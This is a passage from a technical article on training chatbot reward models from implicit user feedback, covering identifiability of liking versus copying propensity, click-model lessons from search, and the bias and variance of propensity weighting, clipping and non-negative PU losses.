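### Every split that fits the copies is a fixed point

One might hope that ImplicitRM's training would find the right split anyway, as it keeps re-estimating the hidden groups. It has no way to. Take a response with copy rate $c$, and write $f$ for the reward model's score and $g$ for the estimated propensity. Leaving out the small constant $\varepsilon$, the soft label is 1 if the user copies the response and $f(1-g)/(1-fg)$ if not, so on average it is

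$$\mathbb{E}[s\mid X]=c+(1-c)\,\frac{f(1-g)}{1-fg}.$$

Now suppose that the two networks together fit the copy rate, so that $fg=c$. The factor $1-c$ cancels the denominator, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[s\mid X]=fg+f(1-g)=f.$$

This calculation isn't in the ImplicitRM paper, but it follows from the formulas there. The average soft label equals the model's current score. By the same argument with $f$ and $g$ exchanged, the propensity network's average label equals $g$. Both average gradients are therefore zero, so any pair of values whose product is $c$ is a fixed point of training.

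With the habit split, the average label for a chat reply is $0.04+0.96\times0.79=0.80$, which matches the score of 0.80. With the quality split, it is $0.04+0.96\times0.04=0.08$, which matches the score of 0.08. A developer who checks the scores against the soft labels will find that they agree in both cases.

A wrong split that fits the copies is therefore as stable as the right one, so training convergence is no evidence that the unbiasedness theorem's premise holds.

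### What decides the split in practice

A simplified version of the algorithm shows how much the starting values affect where training ends. In this version, each network has a single adjustable number, the log odds of its output for chat replies. The algorithm takes small gradient steps on the average loss at a copy rate of 4%.

| Starting score and propensity | Final score | Final propensity | Chance that a user liked an uncopied reply |
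|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.03 |

All three results fit the copies perfectly. In the top row, the two outputs start equal and the formulas treat them alike, so they stay equal and both end at $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$, which is wrong under both the habit and the quality explanation.

The real method, ImplicitRM, has this symmetry too. Its two networks have the same inputs and the same hidden layers (256 and 64 units), and swapping them leaves the likelihood unchanged. The losses don't determine which network is the reward model and which is the propensity model, so only the developer's naming distinguishes them.

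A positive $\varepsilon$ does technically break the tie. If each response's two outputs can move freely, the only exact fixed point has $f=g$, with both about 0.2 for chat replies. But the pull towards that point is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so it is negligible over a normal training run, and it has nothing to do with what users like.

In a full-sized network, the outputs for different responses share parameters, so the architecture and input features also influence the split. By default, ImplicitRM takes its features from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, a reward model trained on human preferences. A small network on top of it can probably represent a pattern of human approval more easily than a pattern of copying habits. This may well help, but some of the information about what people like then comes from the earlier preference data.

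The choice is more explicit in other methods. *PUe* (2026) adds a regularisation term to keep the estimated propensities from ending up near 1 for labelled examples and near 0 for unlabelled ones. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) starts its algorithm from a propensity halfway between the observed labelling rate and 1. For chat replies, that starting propensity is 0.52, which implies an initial liking rate of 0.08.

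In their simulations, Wang and colleagues didn't test whether ImplicitRM can recover the right split when copying habits differ. They simulated copying by masking liked examples at random until a chosen share, between 10% and 90%, remained visible. Every liked response was therefore equally likely to be copied, whatever its content, so the contrast between knowledge answers and chat replies doesn't arise and copy rates alone rank the responses correctly.

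### Assumptions that settle the answer

Researchers who work on positive and unlabelled data have long known about the problem. Much of the literature is about which assumptions would resolve it, and *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys them.

The most common assumption is a constant propensity, called *selected completely at random*. If $p$ is the same for every response, then $c(X)=p\,r(X)$, so the copy rates are proportional to the liking rates. The log then determines the order of the responses by liking rate and the ratios between those rates. In the example, this assumption excludes the habit explanation from the start and implies that users like chat replies a tenth as often as knowledge answers.

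To get the actual liking rates, the developer also needs the value of $p$. Bekker and Davis list four conditions that make it identifiable, from strongest to weakest:

1. Liked and disliked examples do not overlap at all.
2. Some group of examples, which the analyst can pick out by particular attribute values, contains only liked ones.
3. Such a group exists, but picking it out may take a more complicated function of the attributes.
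4. The disliked examples are not a mixture that contains the distribution of the liked ones.

Under the second condition, if every user likes a certain kind of answer and half of them copy it, then $p=0.5$, and the liking rate for chat is 0.08. According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), the assumptions in use all attribute as many missing labels as possible to rare labelling rather than to a lack of positives. For the two categories in the example, that rule gives the smallest possible propensity, 0.4, so everyone likes the knowledge answers and 10% of users like the chat replies.

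But the question for a chatbot is whether the propensity is constant. The weaker *probabilistic gap* assumption lets $p$ vary but requires it to rise with $r$. This makes sense for advertisements, since people are more likely to click on the ones that interest them most. Because $p$ and $r$ rise together, their product, the copy rate, still ranks responses correctly, but it no longer gives the ratios. The habit explanation violates this assumption too, because in that case people like both kinds of response equally but copy them at different rates.

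Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) show in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* that when the propensity can vary in any way, infinitely many pairs of propensity and liking rate fit the same data, including the trivial pair in which $p=1$ and every unlabelled example is negative. Conditions 2 to 4 in the list don't help identify such a propensity, but *local certainty* does. This is a version of condition 1 in which the features completely determine the label. For a chatbot, it would mean that either everyone likes a given response or no one does. If even one user copied a response, everyone would have to like it, so its copy rate would be its propensity.

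If 4% of users copy a reply, local certainty implies that 100% of users like it, while a constant propensity of 0.5 implies that 8% do. Both assumptions are considered reasonable in the literature. Local certainty suits the example of objects in photographs, where a cat is either present or not, but people often disagree about chatbot replies.

It is also possible to restrict the shape of the two functions. Gerych and colleagues give a second method that allows uncertain labels, but it assumes a linear propensity, and it needs some region where every example is positive. Furmańczyk and colleagues assume that $r$ and $p$ are both logistic functions of the features,

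$$c(x)=\sigma(\beta_0+\beta^{\top}x)\,\sigma(\gamma_0+\gamma^{\top}x),$$

and prove that the copy rates then determine both sets of coefficients, except that nothing shows which set belongs to which function. To break the tie, they assume that the coefficients for liking are larger in total absolute size.

This theorem is the closest result to a guarantee for ImplicitRM's pair of networks, but it doesn't apply to them. It requires the copy rate at every value of the features and doesn't help with just two categories. It also assumes the logistic form, whereas ImplicitRM's networks have hidden layers and can represent far more shapes. Like any result of this kind, it relies on the assumed form to determine an answer that the data alone can't. If real copying habits follow some other curve, the method will still return a single answer, which may be wrong.

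| Assumption | What the log then determines | A chat reply with a 4% copy rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The product $rp$ | Liked by 4% to 100% of users |
| Constant propensity | Ratios of liking rates | A tenth as popular as a knowledge answer with a 40% copy rate |
| Constant propensity, and a kind of answer that everyone likes and half copy | Liking rates | Liked by 8% |
| Propensity rises with liking | Order of liking rates | Less popular than a knowledge answer with a 40% copy rate |
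| Local certainty | Propensities of liked responses | Liked by 100% |

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) proposes a test of whether the propensity is constant. If it is, the labelled examples are a random sample of the positives and should have the same mix of features. In the example, with equal numbers of knowledge answers and chat replies, 91% of the copied responses are knowledge answers. The test should pass under the quality explanation, where knowledge answers also make up 91% of the liked responses, and fail under the habit explanation, where they make up only 50%. Computing the percentage for liked responses, however, requires knowing which uncopied responses users liked. The procedure therefore begins by identifying the positives among the unlabelled examples. This step has guarantees in an idealised scenario, but a developer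 who could do it reliably for chat replies would have little need for the test.

### Lessons from search engines

Search engines have a similar problem with clicks, because users click more on results near the top of the page. In *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, Oosterhuis (2022) examines which kinds of clicking behaviour it is possible to correct for. The analysis covers methods that convert each click or non-click into a number and average the results, which includes inverse propensity weighting and nearly every other click correction in the field.

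Let a click count as $h_1$ and a non-click as $h_0$, where both may depend on how the search engine displayed the item but not on how relevant it is. If users click with probability $P$, the average converges to

$$P\,h_1+(1-P)\,h_0=h_0+(h_1-h_0)\,P.$$

For the estimate to be unbiased, this must equal the item's relevance $R$, which is the probability that a user prefers it. Solving for $P$ gives

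$$P=\frac{R-h_0}{h_1-h_0}.$$

So if the developer can't control how the system displays items, the correction can be unbiased only if the click probability is an *affine* (straight-line) function of relevance. Inverse propensity weighting is the case $h_1=1/p$ and $h_0=0$, where the line passes through the origin with slope $p$. The correction for flipped labels also fits this form, but its line starts above zero because some users click by mistake.

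Many kinds of reasonable behaviour aren't affine. Suppose users compare all the items on a page and choose each with a probability equal to its relevance divided by the total. If the relevance of the other items adds up to 0.01, an item with a relevance of 0.1 gets a click 91% of the time and one with a relevance of 0.9 gets a click 99% of the time. No fixed values of $h_1$ and $h_0$ can turn this curve into a line. The same problem would arise in a chatbot that offers several drafts and lets the user copy the best, or if people copied more readily the more they liked a response. In the latter case, if $p=r$, for instance, the copy rate is $r^2$, and the developer would have to know how much users like a response to choose its weight.

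Being affine is necessary but not sufficient, because the developer also has to know the line's slope and intercept. The developer can estimate these by fitting a complete model of clicks that includes relevance among its parameters. ImplicitRM does much the same with copies. Oosterhuis proves that the estimates from such models converge to the truth only if, with unlimited data, the true relevances are the only ones that minimise the loss. This condition can fail even for a correct model, as in a small example where four items appear in two different orders and each click probability is the item's relevance times a factor for its position.

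| Item | Click probability in ranking 1 | Click probability in ranking 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 (position 1) | 0.72 (position 2) |
| B | 0.64 (position 2) | 0.80 (position 1) |
| C | 0.40 (position 3) | 0.10 (position 4) |
| D | 0.05 (position 4) | 0.20 (position 3) |

If the factor for position 1 is 1, then A's relevance is 0.9, B's is 0.8, and the factor for position 2 is 0.8. C and D never appear in the top two positions, so the data show only that C is twice as relevant as D, and C's relevance could be anything from 0.4 to 1.

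Logs like these can still show that a click model is wrong. If an item's click rate is the product of a position effect and the item's relevance, then moving from position 2 to position 1 must raise every item's click rate by the same factor. Here it rises by a factor of 1.25 for both A and B. If B's click rate had doubled instead, the model would be wrong. But a good fit doesn't confirm the relevance estimates, because these data fit the model and still don't determine C's relevance.

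Sometimes we can tell that a feedback model is wrong without any data. Unbiased LambdaMART, a ranking method from 2019, assumes that at each position the probability of a click is a constant times the item's relevance $R$, and the probability of no click is another constant times $1-R$. These probabilities must sum to 1. Oosterhuis points out that if items with different relevances appear at the same position, both constants must be 1, which means there was no bias to correct.

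Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) turn the problem of C and D into a general test in *Identifiability Matters*. They assume that the probability of a click is the item's relevance times the probability that it is observed, which depends on a *bias factor* such as position. They draw a dot for each value of the bias factor and connect two dots if the same item appears in the log under both values. The log determines relevance, up to a single overall multiple, if and only if a path connects every dot to every other.

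To see why, suppose a developer fits the clicks exactly but with the wrong observation probabilities. An item that appears under two bias factors has the same estimated relevance under both, so the observation probabilities for the two factors must be wrong by the same multiple. All factors connected in the graph therefore share that multiple. If the graph has two disconnected parts, the developer can multiply all the relevances in one part by any constant and divide its observation probabilities by the same constant without changing any click probability.

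The copy log allows this freedom. If "knowledge" and "chat" are the bias factors, nothing connects them, because no response is both. Dividing the liking rate for chat by ten and multiplying its propensity by ten turns the habit explanation into the quality explanation. The problem is worse for ImplicitRM because its propensity network takes the whole prompt and response as input, so every distinct response can have its own bias factor. Chen and colleagues open with this case, in which a model can give every item a relevance of 1 and put all the variation in clicks into the observation probabilities.

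In their simulations, a model could fit the clicks almost perfectly and still estimate relevance poorly. One method, Regression-EM, fills in missing labels with the same formula as ImplicitRM. On a log whose graph had two separate parts, its mean squared error on click probabilities was below $10^{-8}$, but its relevance estimates had a correlation of only 0.58 with the truth, compared with 0.52 for a model that made no correction. Another method, DLA, did not improve with more clicks when the graph was disconnected.

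Starting values also mattered outside the simplified example. In a larger simulation built on Yahoo search data, DLA's correlation with true relevance was 0.75 when all observation probabilities started at 1 and 0.62 when they started at random. The error on clicks was the same in both cases.

Real logs can have this problem too. Chen and colleagues examined TianGong-ST, a large search engine log. When they combined position with the type of result, they counted 20,704 bias factors, and the graph split into 2,900 separate pieces. With position alone, the graph was connected, because the search engine had sometimes shown the same results in a different order. A richer model of user behaviour is more realistic, but it makes the relevances harder to identify.

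The remedy is to show some items under new conditions. Connecting a graph in $K$ pieces takes only $K-1$ well-chosen swaps, and in the simulation with two pieces, one swap raised Regression-EM's correlation from 0.58 to 0.98. A chatbot developer can do something similar by moving the copy button or comparing the same responses on phones and computers. But this works only for conditions that are separate from the response. The developer can't show a piece of friendly conversation as a knowledge answer to see whether people copy it more.

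Chen and colleagues also propose merging bias factors that probably have similar observation probabilities. This needs no experiment, but the resulting error grows with the difference between the probabilities. Merging chat with knowledge would assume the quality explanation without testing it.

### Users who want different things

Users come to a chatbot with different aims, which can affect both what they like and what they copy. Statisticians call this *confounding*.

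Suppose that half the people who ask how to reverse a list in Python are working programmers, who want a line of code, and the other half are learners, who want an explanation. Among programmers, 90% like a one-line answer and 30% like a long explanation, and for learners the figures are reversed. Overall, 60% of users like each answer. But programmers copy 60% of what they like, and learners copy 5%. The copy rates are then

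$$\begin{aligned}\text{one line:}\quad&0.5\times0.9\times0.6+0.5\times0.3\times0.05=0.28,\\ \text{explanation:}\quad&0.5\times0.3\times0.6+0.5\times0.9\times0.05=0.11.\end{aligned}$$

The one-line answer gets about two and a half times as many copies, although users like both equally. The prompt is the same for both, so adding detail about it wouldn't help. Measuring how often the average user copies answers they like wouldn't help either. That rate is 0.325, and dividing the copy rates by it gives liking rates of 0.85 and 0.35 instead of 0.6 for both. The correct propensities would be 0.46 for the one-line answer and 0.19 for the explanation, because different users like each one. To calculate these, the developer would need to know who likes what, and that is what they are trying to estimate.

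If the log recorded each user's aim, the developer could treat the two groups separately. This would remove the confounding, but each group's propensity would still be unknown, so the problem of the product would recur within each group.

Many chatbots also adapt to their users, which adds a second distortion. Suppose the chatbot detects which users are learning and sends them 90% of its explanations. Of the people who see an explanation, 84% like it, but only 60% of all users would. Even a complete set of honest ratings from this log would overstate how much the average user likes explanations. Assigning answers at random in a small share of conversations would correct this, because each kind of answer would reach a representative mix of users in those conversations.

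### What extra data can settle

To separate liking from copying, the developer needs information about one of them from a source other than copies. Other log data, such as follow-up complaints, is of limited help because people also differ in how readily they complain.

The developer could set the probability of asking for feedback by having the chatbot request a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after a random 1% of chat replies. If everyone answered, the share of thumbs-ups would be an unbiased estimate of $r$. But many people won't answer, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. If 30% answer and 70% of them like the reply, the true liking rate is between 0.21, if everyone who stayed silent disliked it, and 0.91, if they all liked it. That range is wide, but it excludes the quality explanation's 0.08.

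The developer can narrow the range by also randomising how much the chatbot does to get an answer. Suppose a more convenient form raises the response rate to 60%, and 55% of these answers are positive. The range is now 0.33 to 0.73. This also means only 40% of the additional respondents liked the reply, so silence is associated with dissatisfaction, and the people who answered the original request were not typical.

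Another option is to obtain explicit labels for a random subsample of the log. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) mentions this as a way to estimate the overall share of positives. A few labels are enough to choose between the two explanations for chat, because users would like about eight in ten random replies under the habit explanation and about one in ten under the quality explanation. With 100 labels and a liking rate of 0.8, the margin of error is about 0.08, which puts the propensity between 0.045 and 0.056.

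However, the labels have to cover each kind of response. Suppose half of all responses are chat and half are knowledge answers, and the developer knows only that users like 44% of responses overall. The liking rate for chat could still be anywhere from 4% to 48%, with the rate for knowledge answers making up the difference. Collecting 100 labels for each of a thousand kinds of response would take 100,000 labels, which approaches the amount of annotation that the logs were meant to replace. The labels should also come from the users themselves, since a paid annotator's opinion of a chat reply may differ from theirs.

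If neither option is practical, the developer can still work out how much the answer depends on the unknown propensity $p$. We know $p$ can't be higher than 1, and it can't be lower than the copy rate $c$, because the liking rate $r=c/p$ would then be higher than 1. So $r$ must lie between $c$ and 1. For chat replies, that range is 0.04 to 1, and more log data will not narrow it.

Suppose a small study of volunteers suggests that satisfied users copy between 3% and 10% of chat replies. A propensity of 0.10 gives a liking rate of 0.4. A propensity below 0.04 is impossible, because more than 100% of users would have to like the replies. So the liking rate is between 0.4 and 1, and the chance that a user liked an uncopied reply is between 0.38 and 1. These *sensitivity bounds* are valid if the assumed range is right and people copy only what they like.

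Comparisons between responses need even less. Users like chat replies less than knowledge answers exactly when

$$\frac{p_{\text{chat}}}{p_{\text{knowledge}}}>\frac{c_{\text{chat}}}{c_{\text{knowledge}}}=\frac{0.04}{0.40}=0.1.$$

To draw that conclusion, a developer has to argue that satisfied users are less than ten times as likely to copy a knowledge answer as a chat reply. For two answers to the same prompt with copy rates of 12% and 10%, a difference of just 20% in propensity is enough to reverse the order. The developer can train one reward model at each end of the plausible range of propensities and compare how they rank the responses to each prompt. It makes sense to spend the budget for explicit labels first on the prompts where the rankings differ.

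## What happens when propensities are wrong or very small?

Outside evidence about propensities, such as randomised requests for feedback, gives the developer estimates and not exact values. Write $\hat p(X)$ for the estimated propensity and $p(X)$ for the true one. With thumbs, where every rated response shows its label, the loss that the developer can actually compute is

$$\hat L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{T_i}{\hat p(X_i)}\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

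### The bias from a wrong propensity

As in the original proof, hold the prompts, responses and labels fixed and average over who gives feedback. Each $T_i$ averages $p(X_i)$, which no longer cancels the denominator. Subtracting the ideal loss leaves

$$\text{bias}=\frac1N\sum_i\left(\frac{p(X_i)}{\hat p(X_i)}-1\right)\ell_i(\theta).$$

Schnabel and colleagues derive the same formula, with the opposite sign because they subtract the estimate from the truth.

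Only the ratio of the true propensity to the estimated one matters, so the same error can be harmless for one kind of response and serious for another. Estimating 0.51 when the true value is 0.50 reduces a response's weight by 2%. Estimating 0.02 when the true value is 0.01 is an error of the same size, but it halves the weight of that kind of response, and a longer log won't correct it. Underestimates can be worse, because they can inflate a response's weight without limit, while an overestimate can at most remove that kind of response from the loss. *Estimating Propensity for Causality-based Recommendation without Exposure Data* (Liu, Fang and Wu, 2023) warns of very large biases for this reason when an estimated propensity is close to zero.

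A biased loss can still produce a good reward model. For any given $X$, the expected loss is $p/\hat p$ times what it should be, and multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. A network that can fit each kind of response separately will therefore learn the right scores from enough thumb ratings. The weights matter when the network must trade accuracy on one kind of response for accuracy on another, as when data or capacity is limited. A wrong propensity does more harm with copy data, because the estimated liking rate is the copy rate divided by the propensity.

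Thumbs ratings lose this protection if users' decision to rate depends on whether they like the response. Suppose 60% of users like a response, and 5% of satisfied users rate it but 10% of dissatisfied ones do. The overall propensity is $0.6\times0.05+0.4\times0.10=0.07$. Even if a developer estimates this perfectly, only $0.03/0.07=43\%$ of the weighted ratings will be positive, instead of 60%. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) shows that adding a few ratings from randomly chosen items does not remove this kind of bias if the developer uses them only to tune the propensity model.

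Schnabel and colleagues are more optimistic, and argue that estimated propensities need only be better than the assumption that every rating is equally likely to appear. To test this, they estimated propensities from smaller and smaller random samples of ratings. The weighted estimates of a model's error were never less accurate than the plain average, and were sometimes more accurate than estimates weighted by the true propensities. But in that simulation, the chance of seeing a rating depended only on its number of stars, and the propensity model assumed the same. The test therefore covers noisy estimates from a correctly specified model, but doesn't show what happens when the model is misspecified.

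An estimated propensity can work better than the true one. In the earlier log of 50 factual answers and 50 chat replies, suppose users happen to rate 25 factual answers and 8 chat replies, though they rate only 5 chat replies on average. With the true propensity of 0.1, each chat rating has a weight of 10, so chat counts as 80 responses instead of 50. With the observed rate of $8/50=0.16$, the weight is 6.25 and chat counts as exactly 50.

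### The variance from a small one

If users act independently, each $T_i$ has a variance of $p(X_i)(1-p(X_i))$, and the variance of the loss is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat L(\theta)\big]=\frac1{N^2}\sum_i\frac{p(X_i)\,(1-p(X_i))}{\hat p(X_i)^2}\,\ell_i(\theta)^2.$$

With correct propensities, the fraction simplifies to $1/p-1$, so each response contributes its squared loss multiplied by 1 at a propensity of 0.5, by 9 at 0.1 and by 99 at 0.01.

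Suppose a log of 10,000 responses is half factual answers and half chat replies. The factual answers have a propensity of 0.5 and a loss of 0.2, and the chat replies have a propensity of 0.01 and a loss of 0.8. Users would rate about 2,500 factual answers and 50 chat replies. Each of those 50 chat ratings has a weight of 100, and together they account for 80% of the estimated loss.

A common way to express the damage is the *effective sample size*. For weights $w_i$ on the rated examples, it is

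$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

When all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of ratings. Here it is $10{,}000^2/510{,}000\approx196$, so as a rule of thumb, the 2,550 ratings are as informative as 196 equally weighted ones. But the effective sample size can be high even when one type of response is never rated. If users had rated no chat replies, every remaining weight would be 2 and the effective sample size would be 2,500, even though the log would contain no information about half of the responses.

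### Clipping

The usual remedy is *clipping*, which replaces each estimated propensity $\hat p$ with $\max(\hat p,\tau)$ for some threshold $\tau$. At a threshold of 0.05, a response with a propensity of 0.01 gets a weight of 20 instead of 100. Its variance factor falls from 99 to $0.0099/0.0025$, or about 4, but its expected contribution is only $0.01/0.05$, a fifth of what it should be.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of the log. For the factual and chat example, the mean squared errors are as follows.

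| Logged responses | No clipping | Clipped at 0.02 | Clipped at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.317 | 0.119 | 0.115 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.048 | 0.104 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.041 | 0.103 |

The variance shrinks as the log grows but the bias from clipping doesn't, so a developer should lower the threshold as data accumulate. A chatbot's log may hold millions of responses but only a few hundred of some particular kind, and the reward model's accuracy on that kind depends on those few hundred.

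Oosterhuis gives three reasons that estimators proven unbiased are rarely unbiased in practice: the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the propensities are inaccurate, and researchers clip them. The first two are hard to avoid, but clipping is deliberate and usually has a large effect. Oosterhuis finds it "at least surprising" that most papers on learning from clicks emphasise their unbiased estimators and then use clipped, biased versions in the experiments. In a neighbouring field, *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) likewise constructs unbiased estimators and then caps the propensities in training to reduce variance. Clipping is often sensible, but good results from a clipped loss are not evidence for the value of unbiasedness.

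### Self-normalisation and baselines

*Self-normalisation* means dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. In the example with 100 responses and a true loss of 0.5, it changes the two estimates from 0.34 and 0.74 to 0.43 and 0.57. The result is a weighted average of the observed losses, so it always lies within their range.

An alternative is to subtract a fixed baseline $b$ from every observed loss and add it back at the end:

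$$\hat L_b(\theta)=b+\frac1N\sum_i\frac{T_i}{p(X_i)}\big(\ell_i(\theta)-b\big).$$

This is unbiased for any $b$ chosen in advance, and its variance depends on the squares of $\ell_i-b$ instead of $\ell_i$. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) compares the two corrections on a related task, estimating how well a new policy would do from the logs of an old one. It proves that self-normalisation behaves in large samples like a baseline equal to the true average, which is usually not the best choice. The best baseline's mean squared error is at least as low as self-normalisation's in large samples. Estimating that baseline from the same log reintroduces a small bias, which the developer can avoid by estimating it on separate parts of the data.

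The same algebra applies to missing thumbs ratings. With 10,000 responses and a chat propensity of 0.01, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.056 with ordinary weighting, 0.021 with self-normalisation and 0.004 with the best baseline. That baseline is 0.79, almost equal to the loss on a chat reply, so the heavily weighted ratings barely move the estimate. Losses on real chat replies would vary, so the gain would be smaller.

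Unfortunately, both corrections help to evaluate a reward model but not to train one. For a given log, the sum of the weights is the same whatever the reward model's parameters, so dividing by it doesn't change which model has the lowest loss, as Schnabel and colleagues note. A constant baseline doesn't either. (A separate prediction for each response can, which is the idea behind outcome models.)

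### Why minimising an unbiased loss misleads

As the earlier comparison of two reward models illustrated, training favours models with underestimated losses. This happens in general, because for any fixed $\theta$, the lowest estimated loss is at most $\hat L(\theta)$. Taking expectations of both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\theta'}\hat L(\theta')\Big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[\hat L(\theta)\big]=L_{\mathrm{ideal}}(\theta).$$

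Since this is true for every $\theta$, the lowest estimated loss is on average no higher than the best true loss, and generally lower. For example, if 1,000 reward models all have a true loss of 0.5, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.017, the lowest estimate will average about 0.445. Small propensities widen this gap because they make the estimates more variable.

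Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, found a more extreme version when training a policy directly on logged feedback, without a reward model. The log records which answer an old policy gave, the probability $p_i$ with which it gave that answer, and a loss $\delta_i$. The estimated loss of a new policy $\pi$ is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(y_i|x_i)}{p_i}\,\delta_i,$$

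which is unbiased for any fixed policy. Now suppose there are 1,000 possible prompts and 1,000 possible answers. One answer to each prompt has a loss of −2, all the others have a loss of −1, and the old policy picked answers uniformly at random. If no prompt appears twice in the log, a new policy can simply repeat the logged answers. Each one gets a weight of $1/0.001=1{,}000$, so the estimated loss is −1,000 or lower, although no policy can really do better than −2.

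If 2 is added to every loss, so that the values become 0 and 1, a policy can instead get a low estimate by avoiding every logged answer. All the weights are then zero, so its estimated loss is 0, the lowest possible value, even if all its answers are wrong.

Swaminathan and Joachims call this *propensity overfitting*, because the policy lowers its estimated loss by changing the weights. A simple check is whether the average weight is about 1, as it should be. On a dataset with 22 labels per example, they trained policies with ordinary weighting, plus clipping and a variance penalty. The average weight of the selected policies was 0.000 when all losses were positive and 2.8 when all were negative. The policies trained on positive losses got 17.3 of the 22 labels wrong on average, which is worse than guessing. With self-normalisation, the average weight was 0.94 in both cases and the policies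 got about 2.1 labels wrong. Self-normalisation helps in training here because, unlike in reward modelling, the sum of the weights depends on the policy.

Training a reward model can't change the weights in this way, because $1/\hat p(X_i)$ does not depend on the model's scores. The problem would return if a developer trained the reward model and $\hat p$ together on the weighted loss, since raising every $\hat p(X_i)$ towards 1 would lower that loss, so the propensity model needs a separate loss.

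Reward models can still overfit in the ordinary way. A large network may be able to memorise all 2,550 ratings in the example. Its loss on each rated response would then be close to zero, and so would the weighted sum, whatever the weights, so weighting would have almost no influence on how the network scores the unrated chat replies.

### A guarantee for the selected model

The earlier bound of Schnabel and colleagues for the selected model has a second version for estimated propensities. Under the same conditions, and again with probability at least $1-\eta$,

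$$L_{\mathrm{ideal}}(\hat\theta)\le\hat L(\hat\theta)+\frac{\Delta}{N}\sum_i\left|1-\frac{p(X_i)}{\hat p(X_i)}\right|+\frac{\Delta}{N}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal H|/\eta)}{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i\frac1{\hat p(X_i)^2}}.$$

The first added term comes from errors in the propensities, and the second grows as the estimated propensities get smaller. Raising a small $\hat p$ above its true value increases the first term but reduces the second, so Schnabel and colleagues suggest that overestimating small propensities may help.

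In the factual and chat example, with 1,000 candidates, $\Delta=1$, 95% confidence and correct propensities, the total margin is 1.63 for 10,000 responses. This exceeds the maximum possible loss, so the guarantee is uninformative. Clipping the propensities at 0.05 lowers the margin to 0.73. With a million responses, clipping instead raises the margin from 0.16 to 0.43.

The developer can't compute this bound in practice, because its first term contains the true propensities. It also covers only a finite list of models chosen in advance, while a neural network has infinitely many possible settings. Still, the bound shows that an unbiased loss doesn't always have the best guarantee.

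### When the loss goes below zero

Copies create a further difficulty, because the log contains no confirmed dislikes. With $\ell_{i,1}$ and $\ell_{i,0}$ for the loss on response $i$ under a like and a dislike, the unbiased loss for copies from the correction for flipped labels can be written as

$$\frac1N\sum_i\frac{Y_i}{p(X_i)}\,\ell_{i,1}+\frac1N\sum_i\left(1-\frac{Y_i}{p(X_i)}\right)\ell_{i,0}.$$

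The second sum estimates the loss on disliked responses. It adds up the loss as if every response were disliked, then subtracts an estimate of the part that comes from liked ones. At a propensity of 0.01, a copied response has a weight of 100 on $\ell_{i,1}$ and −99 on $\ell_{i,0}$.

If users like all 10,000 chat replies in a log and copy 100 of them, the negative weights on the copied replies add up to −9,900. This offsets the weight of the 9,900 uncopied replies only if the reward model gives copied and uncopied replies the same score. A network that has memorised the 100 copied texts can raise only those replies' scores. Moving a copied reply from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers its term in the loss from −217 to −455, while the true loss on that reply falls by less than 0.1. As with flipped labels, the term has no lower bound.

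Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, observed this kind of failure with a network trained to separate even from odd handwritten digits. It had 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The unbiased training loss kept falling and went below zero, while the loss on test data rose. Since the true loss on negative examples can't be below zero, they replaced the second sum with

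$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac1N\sum_i\left(1-\frac{Y_i}{p(X_i)}\right)\ell_{i,0}\right\}.$$

Their own version assumes a constant propensity and a known overall share of positives. During training, whenever the second sum is negative for a batch of examples, the algorithm takes a step that raises it.

The new estimate is biased upwards, because the floor raises some estimates and lowers none, but it can still be more accurate. Suppose a log holds 100 chat replies, users like half of them, and each liked reply has a 1% chance of being copied. A fixed reward model gives every reply the same score, with $\ell_{i,0}=1$. The true value of the second sum is 0.5, and its estimate is 1 minus the number of copies. The estimate is 1 with no copies, 0 with one copy, and −1 with two. It averages 0.5, with a mean squared error of about 0.50. The floor turns negative estimates into zeros, which raises the average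 to 0.61 but halves the mean squared error to 0.25.

Kiryo and colleagues prove that the non-negative version's bias shrinks exponentially as data accumulate, and that its mean squared error is lower than the unbiased version's under certain conditions. These include having far more unlabelled than labelled examples and using a loss for which $\ell_{i,1}+\ell_{i,0}=1$. Cross-entropy doesn't meet the condition on the loss. In tests with deep networks, the unbiased version overfitted on all four datasets, and the non-negative version fixed the problem. Wang and colleagues also found the non-negative version more accurate in their simulated copy logs. It remains a standard starting point. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026), for example, adapts it to data with few positives.

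Kiryo and colleagues also tested their method with wrong values for the share of positives, between 80% and 120% of the true share. Underestimates did more harm than overestimates, and on some datasets a slight overestimate gave the best results. They suggest that overestimating the share may help because it moves the method further from the unbiased loss, which overfits.

But the floor applies to the average over all responses, so a large positive value for factual answers can hide a large negative one for chat replies. No correction can supply information that the copies don't contain, either. If the propensity is known to be 0.01 and users like 80% of 1,000 similar chat replies, they will copy about 8, with a standard deviation of 2.8. An estimate of the liking rate from those copies has a standard deviation of 0.28. ImplicitRM avoids negative losses because its soft labels lie between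 0 and 1, but its estimate would have the same uncertainty.

### Why text makes small propensities common

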